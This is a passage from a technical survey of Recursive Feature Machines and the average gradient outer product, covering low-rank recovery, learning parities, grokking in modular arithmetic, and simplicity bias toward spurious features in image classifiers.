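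M starts as the identity, so the first round minimises the sum of squared entries and puts 0 in the gap. ZᵀZ then has diagonal entries 2 and 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 1. With s = 1, the next round fills the gap with M₁₂/M₁₁ = ½, and the following rounds give ¾, ⅞ and so on, halving the distance to 1 each time.

This recursion is a rewritten form of iteratively reweighted least squares, an older family of algorithms that replace a hard minimisation with a series of weighted least-squares problems. Components that came out small in one round get a larger penalty in the next. In an RFM, M⁻¹ sets the penalty. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that every fixed point of the linear RFM is a critical point of the problem

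minimise Σⱼ σⱼ(Z)ᵖ subject to the known entries, with p = 2 − 2s,

where σⱼ(Z) are the singular values of Z. The proof adds a small positive constant ε to the eigenvalues of the AGOP. At s = ½ the objective is the sum of the singular values, the standard convex substitute for rank. At s = 1 the powers give way to logarithms, which favour low rank more strongly but make the problem non-convex.

Convergence results for reweighted least squares also apply to the recursion when its exponent s is between ½ and 1. It is still a conjecture that the recursion fills in a low-rank matrix correctly without the constant ε, though the experiments are encouraging. On random low-rank matrices, the recursion with s = 1 needed up to thousands fewer known entries than a three-layer linear network or direct minimisation of the sum of singular values. In sparse linear regression, s = ½ did best, so no single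 exponent suits every problem.

The formula for p also connects the RFM to deep linear networks. A network with L linear layers that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights minimises the same objective with p = 2/L, which corresponds to s = 1 − 1/L. The ansatz for the first layer has s = 1/L instead. Both exponents are ½ with two layers, but they differ in deeper networks because the RFM's single matrix M represents all the layers before the last. In a balanced network, the product of those layers has a feature matrix equal to the first layer's NFM to the power L − 1, which is the AGOP to the power (L − 1)/L.

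### Soft thresholding

With noisy data one uses a ridge penalty λ instead of matching the labels exactly. Suppose that y = Ex + noise, where the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the sample is infinite. The recursion then treats each singular value σ of E separately. If M gives the corresponding input direction a weight m, the ridge fit estimates σ as σm/(m + λ). The AGOP has the square of this estimate as its eigenvalue, and with s = ½ the new weight is the estimate itself:

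m → σm/(m + λ).

Let E have singular values 3 and 0.5, and let λ = 1. If each weight m starts at 1, the weight for 3 becomes 1.5, then 1.8, then 1.93, and tends to 2. The weight for 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.1, then 0.045, and tends to 0. For a singular value σ, a nonzero limit must satisfy m = σm/(m + λ), so it must equal σ − λ. When σ is at most λ, the only possible limit is zero. The recursion therefore subtracts λ from every singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. This is soft thresholding, which minimises ½(f − σ)² + λ|f| over f. An ordinary ridge fit would instead halve both singular values, leaving both nonzero.

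With s = 1, the new weight is the square of the estimate. The estimate of the large singular value then tends to 2.62, closer to the true value of 3, but the recursion eliminates every singular value below 2, including a value of 1.5 that would survive at s = ½.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, from October 2026, derives this recursion at s = ½ with the constant ε included. With infinite data, the first update finds the relevant directions exactly, and later rounds only change their weights. Near the limit, when ε is negligible, each round multiplies the remaining error for a singular value σ above the threshold λ by λ/σ. This factor is ⅓ for σ = 3, but convergence is slow when σ is just above λ.

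With n samples in d dimensions, the feature matrix differs from its infinite-data counterpart by at most order √(d/n). The bound holds for all rounds at once, so sampling errors don't build up even though every round reuses the same data. It requires uncorrelated inputs with light tails, a true matrix of bounded rank, positive ε and λ, and a sample size at least proportional to d. If the inputs are correlated, the feature directions may rotate from round to round. Another experiment used web text to predict words from their neighbours, with 20,000 input coordinates and about a billion examples. These inputs violate the assumptions, but the feature matrix's distance from that of a reference run on a much larger sample still fell roughly like n^(−1/2).

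### Finding the subspace before predicting well

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so these results don't show whether the AGOP can find the relevant directions of a nonlinear target. The main obstacle for nonlinear targets is that an ordinary kernel learns polynomials one degree at a time. There are about dᵏ/k! products of k different inputs, and a kernel that treats all inputs alike must estimate a coefficient for each product. With n = d^(p+δ) samples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target of degree at most p and almost nothing of the rest.

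In their 2026 paper on the central subspace, Zhu and colleagues assume that the inputs are random vectors of ±1 and that the target is a polynomial in a fixed number r of linear combinations of the input coordinates. They prove that if the part of the target of degree at most p already varies along every relevant direction, the span of the AGOP's r leading eigenvectors converges to the central subspace as the input dimension d grows.

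One of their test targets has a single relevant combination z = u·x:

f(x) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

For Gaussian z, the linear and quartic terms are uncorrelated and each contribute half of the variance. With 100 inputs and 1,000 samples, n is d^1.5, so the theory predicts that a kernel fit learns the linear term and misses the quartic one. Its error is about half the variance of the target, and the same kernel would need on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, samples to predict well. But the gradient of the linear term is u at every point, so the leading eigenvector of the AGOP is close to u. If the lowest-degree term were the product of two combinations, z₁z₂, the theorem would require more than d² = 10,000 samples.

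The proof first shows that the AGOP of the fit is close to the AGOP of the low-degree part of the target. This is the hard step and requires random matrix theory. The Davis–Kahan theorem then bounds the angle between the leading eigenvectors of these two matrices by the size of their difference divided by the gap between the relevant and irrelevant eigenvalues.

The theorem also requires that no single coordinate account for too much of the subspace. With inputs of ±1, the polynomial x₁² − 1 is zero at every data point, so a target that depends on single coordinates can lose terms. If each relevant direction is spread over many coordinates, z is approximately Gaussian and the problem is negligible. In experiments, the method also worked for sparse directions that violate this condition.

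The first RFM update amplifies the relevant directions. Zhu and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that this causes the next kernel fit to learn higher-degree terms. In their experiments, five rounds greatly reduced the prediction error and the error in the subspace.

### Staircases and parities

A proof that covers later rounds exists for a simpler algorithm that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, study targets that depend on a few of the coordinates, such as

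f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

again with inputs of ±1. An ordinary kernel needs on the order of d⁴ samples to fit the last term. The reweighted algorithm can find the coordinates one after another. Its first fit detects x₁ and x₂. Once these have large weights, the product x₁x₂x₃ is about as easy to learn as a linear term in x₃, and finding x₃ does the same for x₄. Targets of this kind are known as staircases.

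The difficulty of a target depends on its leap complexity, which is the largest number of new coordinates any single term brings in when the terms are added in the order that keeps this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase above and 4 for x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone. Zhu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of rounds is enough to learn a target of leap complexity k, with a sample size of order d^p for any p > k − ½. The theorem requires fresh data in every round and a small safeguard weight on every coordinate.

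The ½ comes from a faint signal in the derivatives. If n = d^(p+δ), the fit barely contains the terms of degree p + 1, but they still add about d^(2δ−2) to the AGOP's diagonal entry for each of their coordinates. The entries for irrelevant coordinates are of order 1/d, which is smaller when δ exceeds ½. The algorithm can then detect a coordinate before the kernel has learned any term that contains it.

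The algorithm found all four coordinates of the staircase with 500 inputs and about 270 examples per round. When the researchers rotated the inputs so that the target no longer depended on single coordinates, they used the full AGOP with the same safeguards. This version also recovered the directions, but it needed more samples and about 40 rounds instead of 10. The researchers conjecture that their theorems extend to it.

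Parities of k coordinates are the hard case because no smaller set of those coordinates carries any information about the label, so the leap complexity is k. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran RFMs with a Gaussian kernel for five rounds on parities among 50 inputs. They used 500 examples for two relevant coordinates, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four, and the right coordinates stood out in the feature matrices each time. An ordinary kernel would have to estimate a coefficient for each of the 230,300 products of four coordinates, well over the 50,000 examples used. But an exhaustive search over those products would need only a few dozen examples, since the labels contained no noise. RFMs thus improve on fixed kernels here, but the number of examples they need still grows steeply with k.

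### When the relevant share vanishes

A negative result by Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, seems to contradict these findings. They fit a quadratic target with a fixed number of relevant directions, using Gaussian inputs and a purely quadratic kernel. The prediction is therefore xᵀQx/√2 plus a constant for some symmetric matrix Q, and the AGOP is 2Q². They prove that if the sample size grows more slowly than d^(2−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, the relevant subspace's share of the AGOP's trace tends to zero.

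The trace adds up all the eigenvalues, so many tiny ones can outweigh a single large one. Suppose the target is ((v·x)² − 1)/√2, where v is a unit vector, with d = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The true Q is vvᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 1. With a large ridge, the fitted Q is proportional to vvᵀ plus noise. About 500,000 coefficients each have an error variance near 1/100,000, so the squared errors add up to about 5, and the relevant direction's share of the AGOP's trace is about a sixth. But the noise is spread over a thousand eigenvectors, and its largest eigenvalue is about 0.14. Because the AGOP squares the eigenvalues, the relevant direction is still about 50 times as strong as any other, and the leading eigenvector is close to v.

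The results therefore concern different quantities and don't conflict. The recovery theorem is about the leading eigenvectors, and for a purely quadratic target it requires more than d² samples, a regime the negative result doesn't cover. The theorem for the diagonal algorithm can hold with fewer than d² samples, but it shows only that each relevant entry is larger than each irrelevant one. The irrelevant entries, of order 1/d each, can still add up to most of the trace.

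The trace share does matter to an RFM because its next kernel uses the whole AGOP, not only the leading eigenvectors, so many weak directions together can hide a strong one. But the proposition covers only a single fit, and a direction 50 times as strong as any other may well increase its share in later rounds. Dandi and colleagues expect a similar obstacle for deep RFMs and acknowledge that a full proof would have to track the updates across rounds.

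### Neural low-degree filtering

Dandi and colleagues propose selecting features without fitting a predictor first. Given centred labels y and a layer's inputs z, they compute

C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ

and keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, together with the label-weighted mean of the inputs. They project the inputs onto these directions, pass the result through random weights and a nonlinearity, and repeat the procedure on the new representation. At the end they fit a linear predictor. For Gaussian inputs the first layer's C is the matrix that Li's principal Hessian directions use. For the quadratic target above, a sample much larger than d log d is enough to recover the subspace.

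The method is meant to model gradient descent. If the initial weights are tiny, and much smaller in later layers than in earlier ones, each early training step changes a neuron's weight vector w by a constant term along the label-weighted mean plus a multiple of Cw. Repeated steps therefore amplify the components of w along the eigenvectors of C with large eigenvalues. Which features a network learns first depends on how strongly their squares correlate with the label, compared with the noise in a finite sample.

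This also suggests when depth helps. In one solvable model, there are √d hidden features, each a random quadratic function of the d inputs, and the label is a nonlinear function of a quadratic in those features. A fixed kernel needs on the order of d⁴ samples to do better than a constant prediction. Low-degree filtering recovers the hidden features from somewhat more than d^2.5 samples, which reduces the next layer's task to a quadratic problem in √d variables. On photographs of animals and vehicles, low-degree filtering had a lower test error than networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent when data or training time was limited.

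Its weakness is that C contains only second-order correlations. For the parity of three inputs, every entry of C computed from the raw inputs averages to zero, whereas the RFM found the three coordinates from 5,000 examples. Applying a random nonlinear layer first would restore some signal, since the square of x₁x₂ + x₃ correlates with x₁x₂x₃, but the method would then have to search about d² products. Dandi and colleagues note that using higher-order correlations directly would lead to tensor problems, which can be much harder than finding the eigenvectors of a matrix.

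## Grokking in kernel machines and networks

An RFM learns a parity by finding the few inputs that determine it. Modular addition depends on all its inputs equally, so a model has to learn how they combine. To add two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 modulo p, one adds them and keeps the remainder after division by p, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. A model trains on some of the p² entries in the full addition table and has to predict the rest.

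The usual encoding represents each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. Each input is two such lists joined end to end, and the model has one output for each possible answer. The encoding does not indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

Power and colleagues trained transformers on tables of this kind in 2022 and named the effect grokking. Test accuracy could stay near chance for thousands of steps after training accuracy reached its maximum, then rise to nearly 100 per cent. Most explanations relied on how networks train. For instance, weight decay might slowly replace a memorised solution with one that has smaller weights, or the network might start in the lazy regime and only later begin to learn features.

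A kernel machine with a fixed kernel can't learn this task. With M equal to the identity, the similarity of two pairs depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. The scores for an unseen pair (a, b) therefore come from the training pairs that start with a and those that end with b. But each answer occurs only once in any row or column of the table, so none of these training pairs has the right answer for (a, b). The right answer gets a low score, and test accuracy is close to zero, below chance.

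### An RFM that groks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, ran RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. They used the quadratic and Gaussian kernels with s = ½ and no ridge. Without a ridge, the predictor fits the training labels exactly, so the training loss is zero in every round. With the quadratic kernel, test accuracy and test loss hardly changed in the first eight rounds. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent, well within the 30 rounds run. For addition modulo 59, the test loss began to fall at about round 10, and accuracy reached 100 per cent a few rounds later. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* repeated the modulo-61 experiments with both kernels, training on a random half of the table, and also reached 100 per cent.

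A sudden jump in accuracy can be an artefact of the measure, because each answer counts as either right or wrong even when the model's scores improve smoothly. Mallinar and colleagues therefore also tracked the test loss, which was as flat as accuracy before the jump. Averaging over 61 outputs might have hidden progress on the correct one, but the loss on that output alone was flat too, so the jump over training rounds is real by either measure. The jump with more data may be an artefact of accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel and modulus 97, test accuracy after 30 rounds rose steeply once the training set included about 25 per cent of the table, but the test loss improved gradually as the training set grew.

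### Striped feature matrices

The feature matrix M has 2p rows and columns and divides into four blocks. In a trained RFM, the two diagonal blocks are combinations of the identity and the all-ones matrix, so they treat all numbers alike. The off-diagonal blocks link the first number to the second, and they are circulant: each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. For modulus 3, such a block has the rows

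(c₀, c₁, c₂), (c₂, c₀, c₁), (c₁, c₂, c₀).

In an image of the matrix, the equal entries form diagonal stripes whose direction depends on the operation.

These stripes let a kernel recognise equal sums. Take two pairs, (a, b) and (a′, b′), that share no number in the same position. The quadratic kernel squares xᵀMz, which for these pairs equals

c₍b′−a₎ + c₍b−a′₎

plus a constant, with the subscripts taken modulo p. If the pairs have the same sum, the two subscripts are equal. For example, modulo 5, (1, 3) and (2, 2) both add up to 4, and the expression is c₁ + c₁. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4) have different sums, and the expression is c₃ + c₁. Doubling one number gives a larger square on average than adding two unrelated ones, and here the difference is twice the variance of the c's. Pairs with the same answer are therefore more similar on average, which helps the kernel machine score the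 right answer highest. If all the stripes have the same value, the variance is zero and the advantage disappears.

For multiplication, the stripes become visible only after one reorders the numbers. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Mallinar and colleagues sorted the rows and columns by exponent, which made the blocks circulant.

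### Addition in the Fourier basis

All circulant matrices of a given size have the same eigenvectors. For modulus 3, let ω be the complex number e^(2πi/3), whose cube is 1. Multiplying the block above by the column (1, ω, ω²) gives

(c₀ + c₁ω + c₂ω²) · (1, ω, ω²),

whatever the values of the c's. The same holds for (1, 1, 1) and (1, ω², ω), with other factors in front. These three vectors make up the discrete Fourier basis, so every circulant matrix is diagonal in that basis.

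Modular addition becomes entry-by-entry multiplication in this basis. Up to scale, the number 1 becomes (1, ω, ω²) and the number 2 becomes (1, ω², ω). Their product is (1, ω³, ω³) = (1, 1, 1), which is the transform of 0, and 1 + 2 is 0 modulo 3. The method works for any modulus because multiplying powers of ω adds their exponents. Nanda and colleagues, among others, had already argued that networks use this method, the Fourier multiplication algorithm, for modular addition.

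Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel machine with suitable circulant blocks carries out the same algorithm. Their theorem gives each output its own feature matrix, whereas an RFM has one for all outputs. It also assumes training on the whole table, so the only new inputs it covers are ones that are not pairs of whole numbers. For these inputs, the proof omits a term with the coefficient 1/(2p + 2), but the term is the same for every output, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that the Fourier representation also explains how an RFM learns from part of the table.

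The RFM did not find the solution with the fewest features. A model can place the p numbers evenly around a circle, which takes two coordinates for each of the two inputs, and compute the sum from those four coordinates. The AGOP of such a model has rank four, but the matrices that RFMs and networks learned were not low-rank. So the AGOP does something different here than in the multi-index examples, where it selects a small relevant subspace.

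### Progress that the loss does not show

To see what changes during the eight rounds when the loss is flat, Mallinar and colleagues measured the feature matrix in two ways. Circulant deviation is the sum of squared differences between each entry of an off-diagonal block and the mean of that entry's wrapped diagonal, divided by the sum of the block's squared entries. It is zero for a circulant block and 2/14, or about 0.14, for diag(1, 2, 3). AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current feature matrix and the one at the end of the run.

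Both measures improved steadily, at first almost linearly, while the test loss stayed flat. The training loss doesn't reflect this progress because it is always zero. The test loss falls only once the features are good enough to change the predictions for unseen pairs, and no theorem yet gives the round at which this happens.

Neither measure could have predicted the jump. Circulant deviation requires knowing what the solution looks like and, for multiplication, how to reorder the numbers. AGOP alignment requires the finished model and always ends at 1, so it would also rise in a run that settled on useless features. Circulant deviation is better evidence because it uses a property that helps solve the task.

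Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether circulant features are enough. They filled one column of a block with random numbers between 0 and 1, shifted it to make a circulant block, and transformed the inputs with the resulting feature matrix. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, without recursion, then learned addition and multiplication modulo 61 and did better than the RFM, so almost any circulant block is enough. However, the kernel machine was given the structure that an RFM has to learn.

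### The same stripes in networks

Mallinar and colleagues compared these results with networks with quadratic activations and one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained the networks on half of the table modulo 61, with a weight decay of 1. The networks grokked within 50 epochs, and their first-layer NFM had circulant blocks like those of the RFM. The Pearson correlation between the NFM and the square root of the AGOP was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division. The matrices may have large diagonals, which could account for much of this correlation, so the circulant blocks are more specific evidence that networks and RFMs learn the same features.

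Random circulant transforms also helped networks. Networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the table reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs with transformed inputs, but had not reached it after 3,000 epochs with the plain encoding.

### The star in the corner

The original RFM preprint already contained an example of delayed generalisation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues selected 500 airplane and 53 truck photographs from STL-10, a standard image collection, and added a small star to the upper left corner of each, black or white depending on the class. A network with two hidden layers soon reached nearly 100 per cent training accuracy, with test accuracy at about 80 per cent. As training continued, its first layer came to amplify the pixels of the star, and test accuracy rose to 99.38 per cent. An RFM fitted the training data perfectly throughout, while its test accuracy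 rose from 55.8 to 100 per cent.

This is grokking by the usual definition, and in both tasks better features produced the gain, but modular addition is much harder. The colour of the star correlates directly with the label, so even the label-weighted mean of the images points partly toward the star, whereas in modular addition, knowing only one of the two numbers doesn't make any answer more likely than another. On the photographs, the RFM's test accuracy began only slightly above 50 per cent, the score a model would get by calling every image an airplane, because the test set contained 800 images of each class. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report accuracy but not test loss for this task, so the example doesn't show whether the model made progress that the test loss didn't reflect, which is the surprising part of the modular results.

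### Training sets that are too regular

An RFM trained on all but one entry of the addition table gets the held-out entry wrong, even though holding out so little should make the task easy. *Breaking Data Symmetry* traces this to symmetry. Swapping a and b leaves the sum unchanged, and so does replacing (a, b) with (b − k, a + k) for any k. Each of these exchanges reflects the table across an axis, and every entry lies on exactly one of these axes.

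In one experiment modulo 61, the RFM trained on 3,660 pairs and was tested on the other 61, the pairs (a, a), which stay the same when their two entries are swapped. Test accuracy was 0 per cent. Moving one random training pair to the test set broke the swap symmetry and raised accuracy to 98 per cent with the Gaussian kernel. With the quadratic kernel, accuracy reached 62 per cent after 100 pairs were moved and 91 per cent after 200. In a similar experiment modulo 53, moving each pair together with its mirror image preserved the symmetry and did not help, however many pairs were moved.

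The AGOP of an ideal solution shows why. Suppose the model multiplies each entry of the first list by each entry of the second and adds up the products that belong to the same answer. Then c_k in its AGOP is the share of training pairs for which b − a equals k modulo p. In a random half of the table modulo 61, each difference occurs about 30 times, give or take 4, and this unevenness makes the stripes differ. If the model were trained on the whole table, the stripes would all be equal and therefore useless. If only the pairs (a, a) were left out, c₀ alone would differ from the rest.

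An actual RFM trained without the pairs (a, a) has the same problem. Adding one number to both members of every pair, or multiplying both by the same nonzero number, leaves this training set unchanged and only renames the answers. M starts as the identity, which has the same symmetry, and every update preserves it, so c₁ to c₆₀ remain equal in every round. Such a matrix links each pair only to its mirror image. A pair (a, a) is its own mirror image, so it is linked to no training pair. The RFM therefore never generalises, but the blocks of M are circulant and circulant deviation would be zero.

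The starting features can also break the symmetry. When *Breaking Data Symmetry* started the RFM with features from a different reflection, accuracy on the held-out pairs was 100 per cent with the same symmetric data. Conversely, an RFM that started with the features of one reflection and trained on a random half of the table modulo 29 got an unseen pair right exactly when the training set contained its mirror image. Asymmetric data are therefore needed only when M starts as the identity. The result may not carry over to networks, because they start from random weights, which are not symmetric.

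### Corrupted data

RFMs and networks do equally well on clean tables, but RFMs do much worse when some training labels are wrong. *K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis from UC San Diego, trained both on half of the table modulo 61 and replaced up to 32 per cent of the training labels with wrong ones. The networks' test accuracy stayed above 80 per cent, while that of the RFMs fell sharply and was 68 percentage points lower than the networks' at the highest noise level.

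The kernel machine could handle the noise if it had good features. A Laplace kernel applied to the first-layer output of a network trained with 16 per cent noise was almost perfectly accurate at every noise level. Random circulant features also closed much of the gap. The failure therefore comes from the AGOP update, presumably because a predictor that fits wrong labels has misleading gradients.

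The thesis proposes a modified RFM that multiplies the labels by a power of the kernel matrix, usually the inverse, before each fit. It also uses a larger ridge and averages the AGOP over several rounds. In modular addition, the inverse may help because it reduces the part of the labels that depends on one number alone, which is useless for predicting the sum. Under label noise, the modified RFM closed 64 per cent of the gap to networks on average and roughly matched networks up to 14 per cent noise. *K-Inverse-RFM* reports each method's best test accuracy at any point, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

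RFMs also fell behind when the thesis drew the training pairs with replacement, mainly because this left fewer distinct pairs to learn from. The modification raised accuracy by up to 53 points here. When the inputs were remainders modulo several small numbers instead of single positions, ordinary RFMs and networks both did poorly. The modified RFM, with a power chosen for that encoding, beat the networks in five of six comparisons.

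### Causes of grokking

An RFM groks without layers, weight decay or gradient descent on weights, so none of these is necessary for grokking in general. They may still cause the delay in networks, where several earlier studies found weight decay necessary for grokking on modular arithmetic. Useful features could be slow to develop for different reasons in networks and RFMs.

Mallinar and colleagues also argue against explaining grokking as a late switch from lazy to rich training, since the RFM's features improve from the first rounds. This rules out a switch in which the features stay fixed until test accuracy rises. But an RFM starts with a fixed kernel by construction, so its gradual departure from that kernel resembles a gradual exit from the lazy regime. The evidence from networks is mixed, because AGOP alignment rose from the start in all four tasks but circulant deviation improved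 only after a delay for addition and subtraction.

Intervening in a network's training is a more direct way to study the delay. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty called GrokAlign, the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training points. Its average is the trace of the AGOP, which Mallinar and colleagues had also penalised to induce grokking. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output at x is J(x)x, so any part of the Jacobian that responds only to directions perpendicular to x has no effect on the output there. The penalty pushes training to remove that part, which the ordinary loss does not do directly.

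Walker and colleagues trained fully connected networks from ten random starts per task and counted the epochs until each met a preset criterion for grokking:

| Task | Epochs without penalty | Epochs with GrokAlign | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among 40,000 | 148 | 97 | 1.51 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 265 | 166 | 1.60 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 329 | 6.29 |
| MNIST, squared error | 7,630 | 1,170 | 6.52 |
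| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 101 | 19.76 |

All five differences were statistically significant. However, the speed-ups are measured in epochs rather than computing time, and the penalty requires extra gradient calculations at every step. On modular addition, where the baseline already had a weight decay of 1, the gain was small. The penalty acts on the total size of the AGOP and doesn't specify which directions to keep. The experiment therefore shows that limiting a network's sensitivity can shorten the delay, but not that the AGOP determines which features the network learns.

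## Simplicity bias, spurious features and loss spikes

The star in the corner of the airplane and truck photographs raised test accuracy only because the test photographs had stars too. A classifier that relies on the star is useless on ordinary photographs. The star is a spurious feature, meaning a pattern that goes with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Networks often learn spurious features because they are easy to learn. This is part of a wider tendency called simplicity bias, in which a network uses the simplest of several features that predict the label and neglects the rest.

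*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments in which every feature predicted the label perfectly, but the networks relied only on the simplest one. Randomising all the other features left the outputs unchanged. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines one form of simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. The AGOP of such a function has only a few large eigenvalues.

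Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that the ansatz implies both phenomena. If a predictor relies on an easy cue, changing the cue changes the output a lot, so the AGOP is large in that direction. According to the ansatz, the weights amplify the cue further.

A small example shows how such reinforcement can work. Let the label y be 1 or −1, with inputs x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, so either input alone determines the label. The linear function with the smallest weights that fits the labels is 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂, and x₁ supplies 90 per cent of its output. An RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, with s = 1, then weights the inputs 9 to 1 and fits again. In the second fit x₁ supplies 98.8 per cent of the output, and in the third 99.98 per cent.

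But x₁ had its advantage before the AGOP was applied, because it was larger. If the inputs were equal in size, each would supply half of the output in every round. The AGOP also doesn't always reinforce an advantage. The gradient here always points along (3, 1), so an RFM that uses the full AGOP keeps the shares at 90% and 10%.

### Digits, stars and lipstick

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea on three image tasks. For the first, they joined CIFAR-10 photographs to MNIST digits, with a different digit for each kind of object, and trained a network with five hidden layers on 50,000 of these pairs. The diagonal of the first layer's NFM was large at the digit's pixels and small at the photograph's. The correlation between the NFM and the AGOP was 0.85. This is lower than in the first layers of their other image networks (0.95 or more), but high enough to confirm that the output was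 most sensitive to the digit.

The second task used 1,000 photographs of trucks and planes, with a gold star on each truck and a black star on each plane. The star fitted into a 7-by-8-pixel patch, less than 1 per cent of the image, and the feature matrices highlighted only that patch.

The experimenters had planted the cue in both of those tasks, but not in the third, where they trained a network on 40,000 CelebA photographs to detect lipstick. The network was right on 90.79 per cent of the test images, but the diagonals of the NFM and the AGOP unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points when the experimenters gave every test face the same person's lips, but by 27.22 points, to about 64 per cent, when they did the same with the eyes. An RFM trained on the task lost 6.02 points without the original lips and 39.06 without the original eyes.

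People who wear lipstick probably wear eye make-up more often too, so the eyes are a plausible shortcut. The AGOP pointed to this unexpected dependence, and an intervention confirmed it. The comparison somewhat favours the eyes, because their mask was derived from the AGOP and so covered the most sensitive pixels. Replacing an equally large region elsewhere on the face would have been a useful control. The detection doesn't depend on the ansatz, since any differentiable classifier has an AGOP. The ansatz adds only that the first layer's weights show the same pattern.

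### Keeping 2 per cent of the pixels

In many face tasks, the large diagonal entries of the feature matrix correspond to a small part of the image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept the 2 per cent of values in each photograph with the largest diagonal entries (553 of 27,648) and set the rest to zero. They then trained a new network from random weights on the masked images. It was consistently more accurate than the original network.

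They did the same with RFMs, with these results:

| Task | Pixels kept (%) | Accuracy, full image (%) | Accuracy, masked image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.42 | 90.92 | 94.06 |
| Moustache | 1.66 | 88.15 | 91.32 |
| Goatee | 3.40 | 89.40 | 91.19 |
| Eyebrows | 1.44 | 74.36 | 78.11 |
| Rosy cheeks | 2.43 | 86.66 | 88.72 |
| Smiling | 1.76 | 89.62 | 91.24 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues present this as evidence for the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the whole network's performance. Setting an input to zero has the same effect as deleting its column of first-layer weights, so the masked network is in a sense 98 per cent pruned in that layer.

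However, the original hypothesis concerns particular connections whose initial weights happen to make training effective. This experiment discarded the initial weights and left every later layer at full size. RFMs also improved, by 1.6 to 3.8 points, even though kernel machines have no subnetworks or random initialization. The experiment shows that removing irrelevant pixels helps a model learn from limited data, but it doesn't test whether lucky initial weights exist.

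Masking can also entrench a shortcut. A mask made from the lipstick network's feature matrix would keep the eyes and might well remove the lips. The problem would not show up in test accuracy, because the eyes also predict lipstick in the test photographs.

### Why the easy cue comes first

The ansatz relates the weights to a predictor that already relies on the cue, but it doesn't explain why the predictor came to rely on it. A plausible explanation is that the first kernel fit favours low-degree functions. If one cue is linear in the inputs and the other is not, the first fit contains mostly the linear one, which then dominates the first AGOP. The joined images are consistent with this, since a linear classifier on raw pixels gets about 92 per cent of MNIST digits right but only about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs. The colour of the star is also a linear cue.

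In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result of this kind for networks. Each input consists of d numbers, each equal to 1 or −1, and its label is −x₁x₂. The third number, x₃, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. They train both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

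Early in training, the weights' components along the cue, x₃, and the true signal, x₁x₂, can both grow exponentially at similar rates. But each step also adds a constant amount to each component, and this amount is about √d times smaller for the signal. With d = 10,000 inputs, this gives the cue a hundredfold head start. Once the network predicts most examples correctly from the cue, those examples have almost no loss left, so they hardly change the weights and the signal component stops growing. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100 per cent on examples where the cue is right and to zero where it is wrong. By then, the network has seen enough data that it would have learned the signal if the cue had been absent.

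When exceptions are more common, the network can eventually learn the signal too. In simulations with 100 inputs, some neurons eventually learned x₁x₂ while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a growth rate for the signal in an idealised model with one neuron. The rate is 0.40 when 10 per cent of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1 per cent are, so the signal takes more than four times as long to overtake the cue at 1 per cent.

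Degree therefore explains a good deal, but I doubt that it explains the lipstick network, because nothing suggests that eye make-up is a lower-degree function of the pixels than lipstick is. The strength of a cue matters as well. In a simple model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the network learns the spurious cue faster exactly when

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

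where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature and α is the share of examples in which the spurious one agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious cue needs to be only 11 per cent stronger.

The optimiser and the nonlinearity can also change which features a network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on MNIST images with one added spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better than the Muon optimiser because the SGD-trained network relied more on the digit. When the pixel was bright, SGD did worse. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the nonlinearity could shift whether a network relied on the MNIST or the CIFAR half of a joined image.

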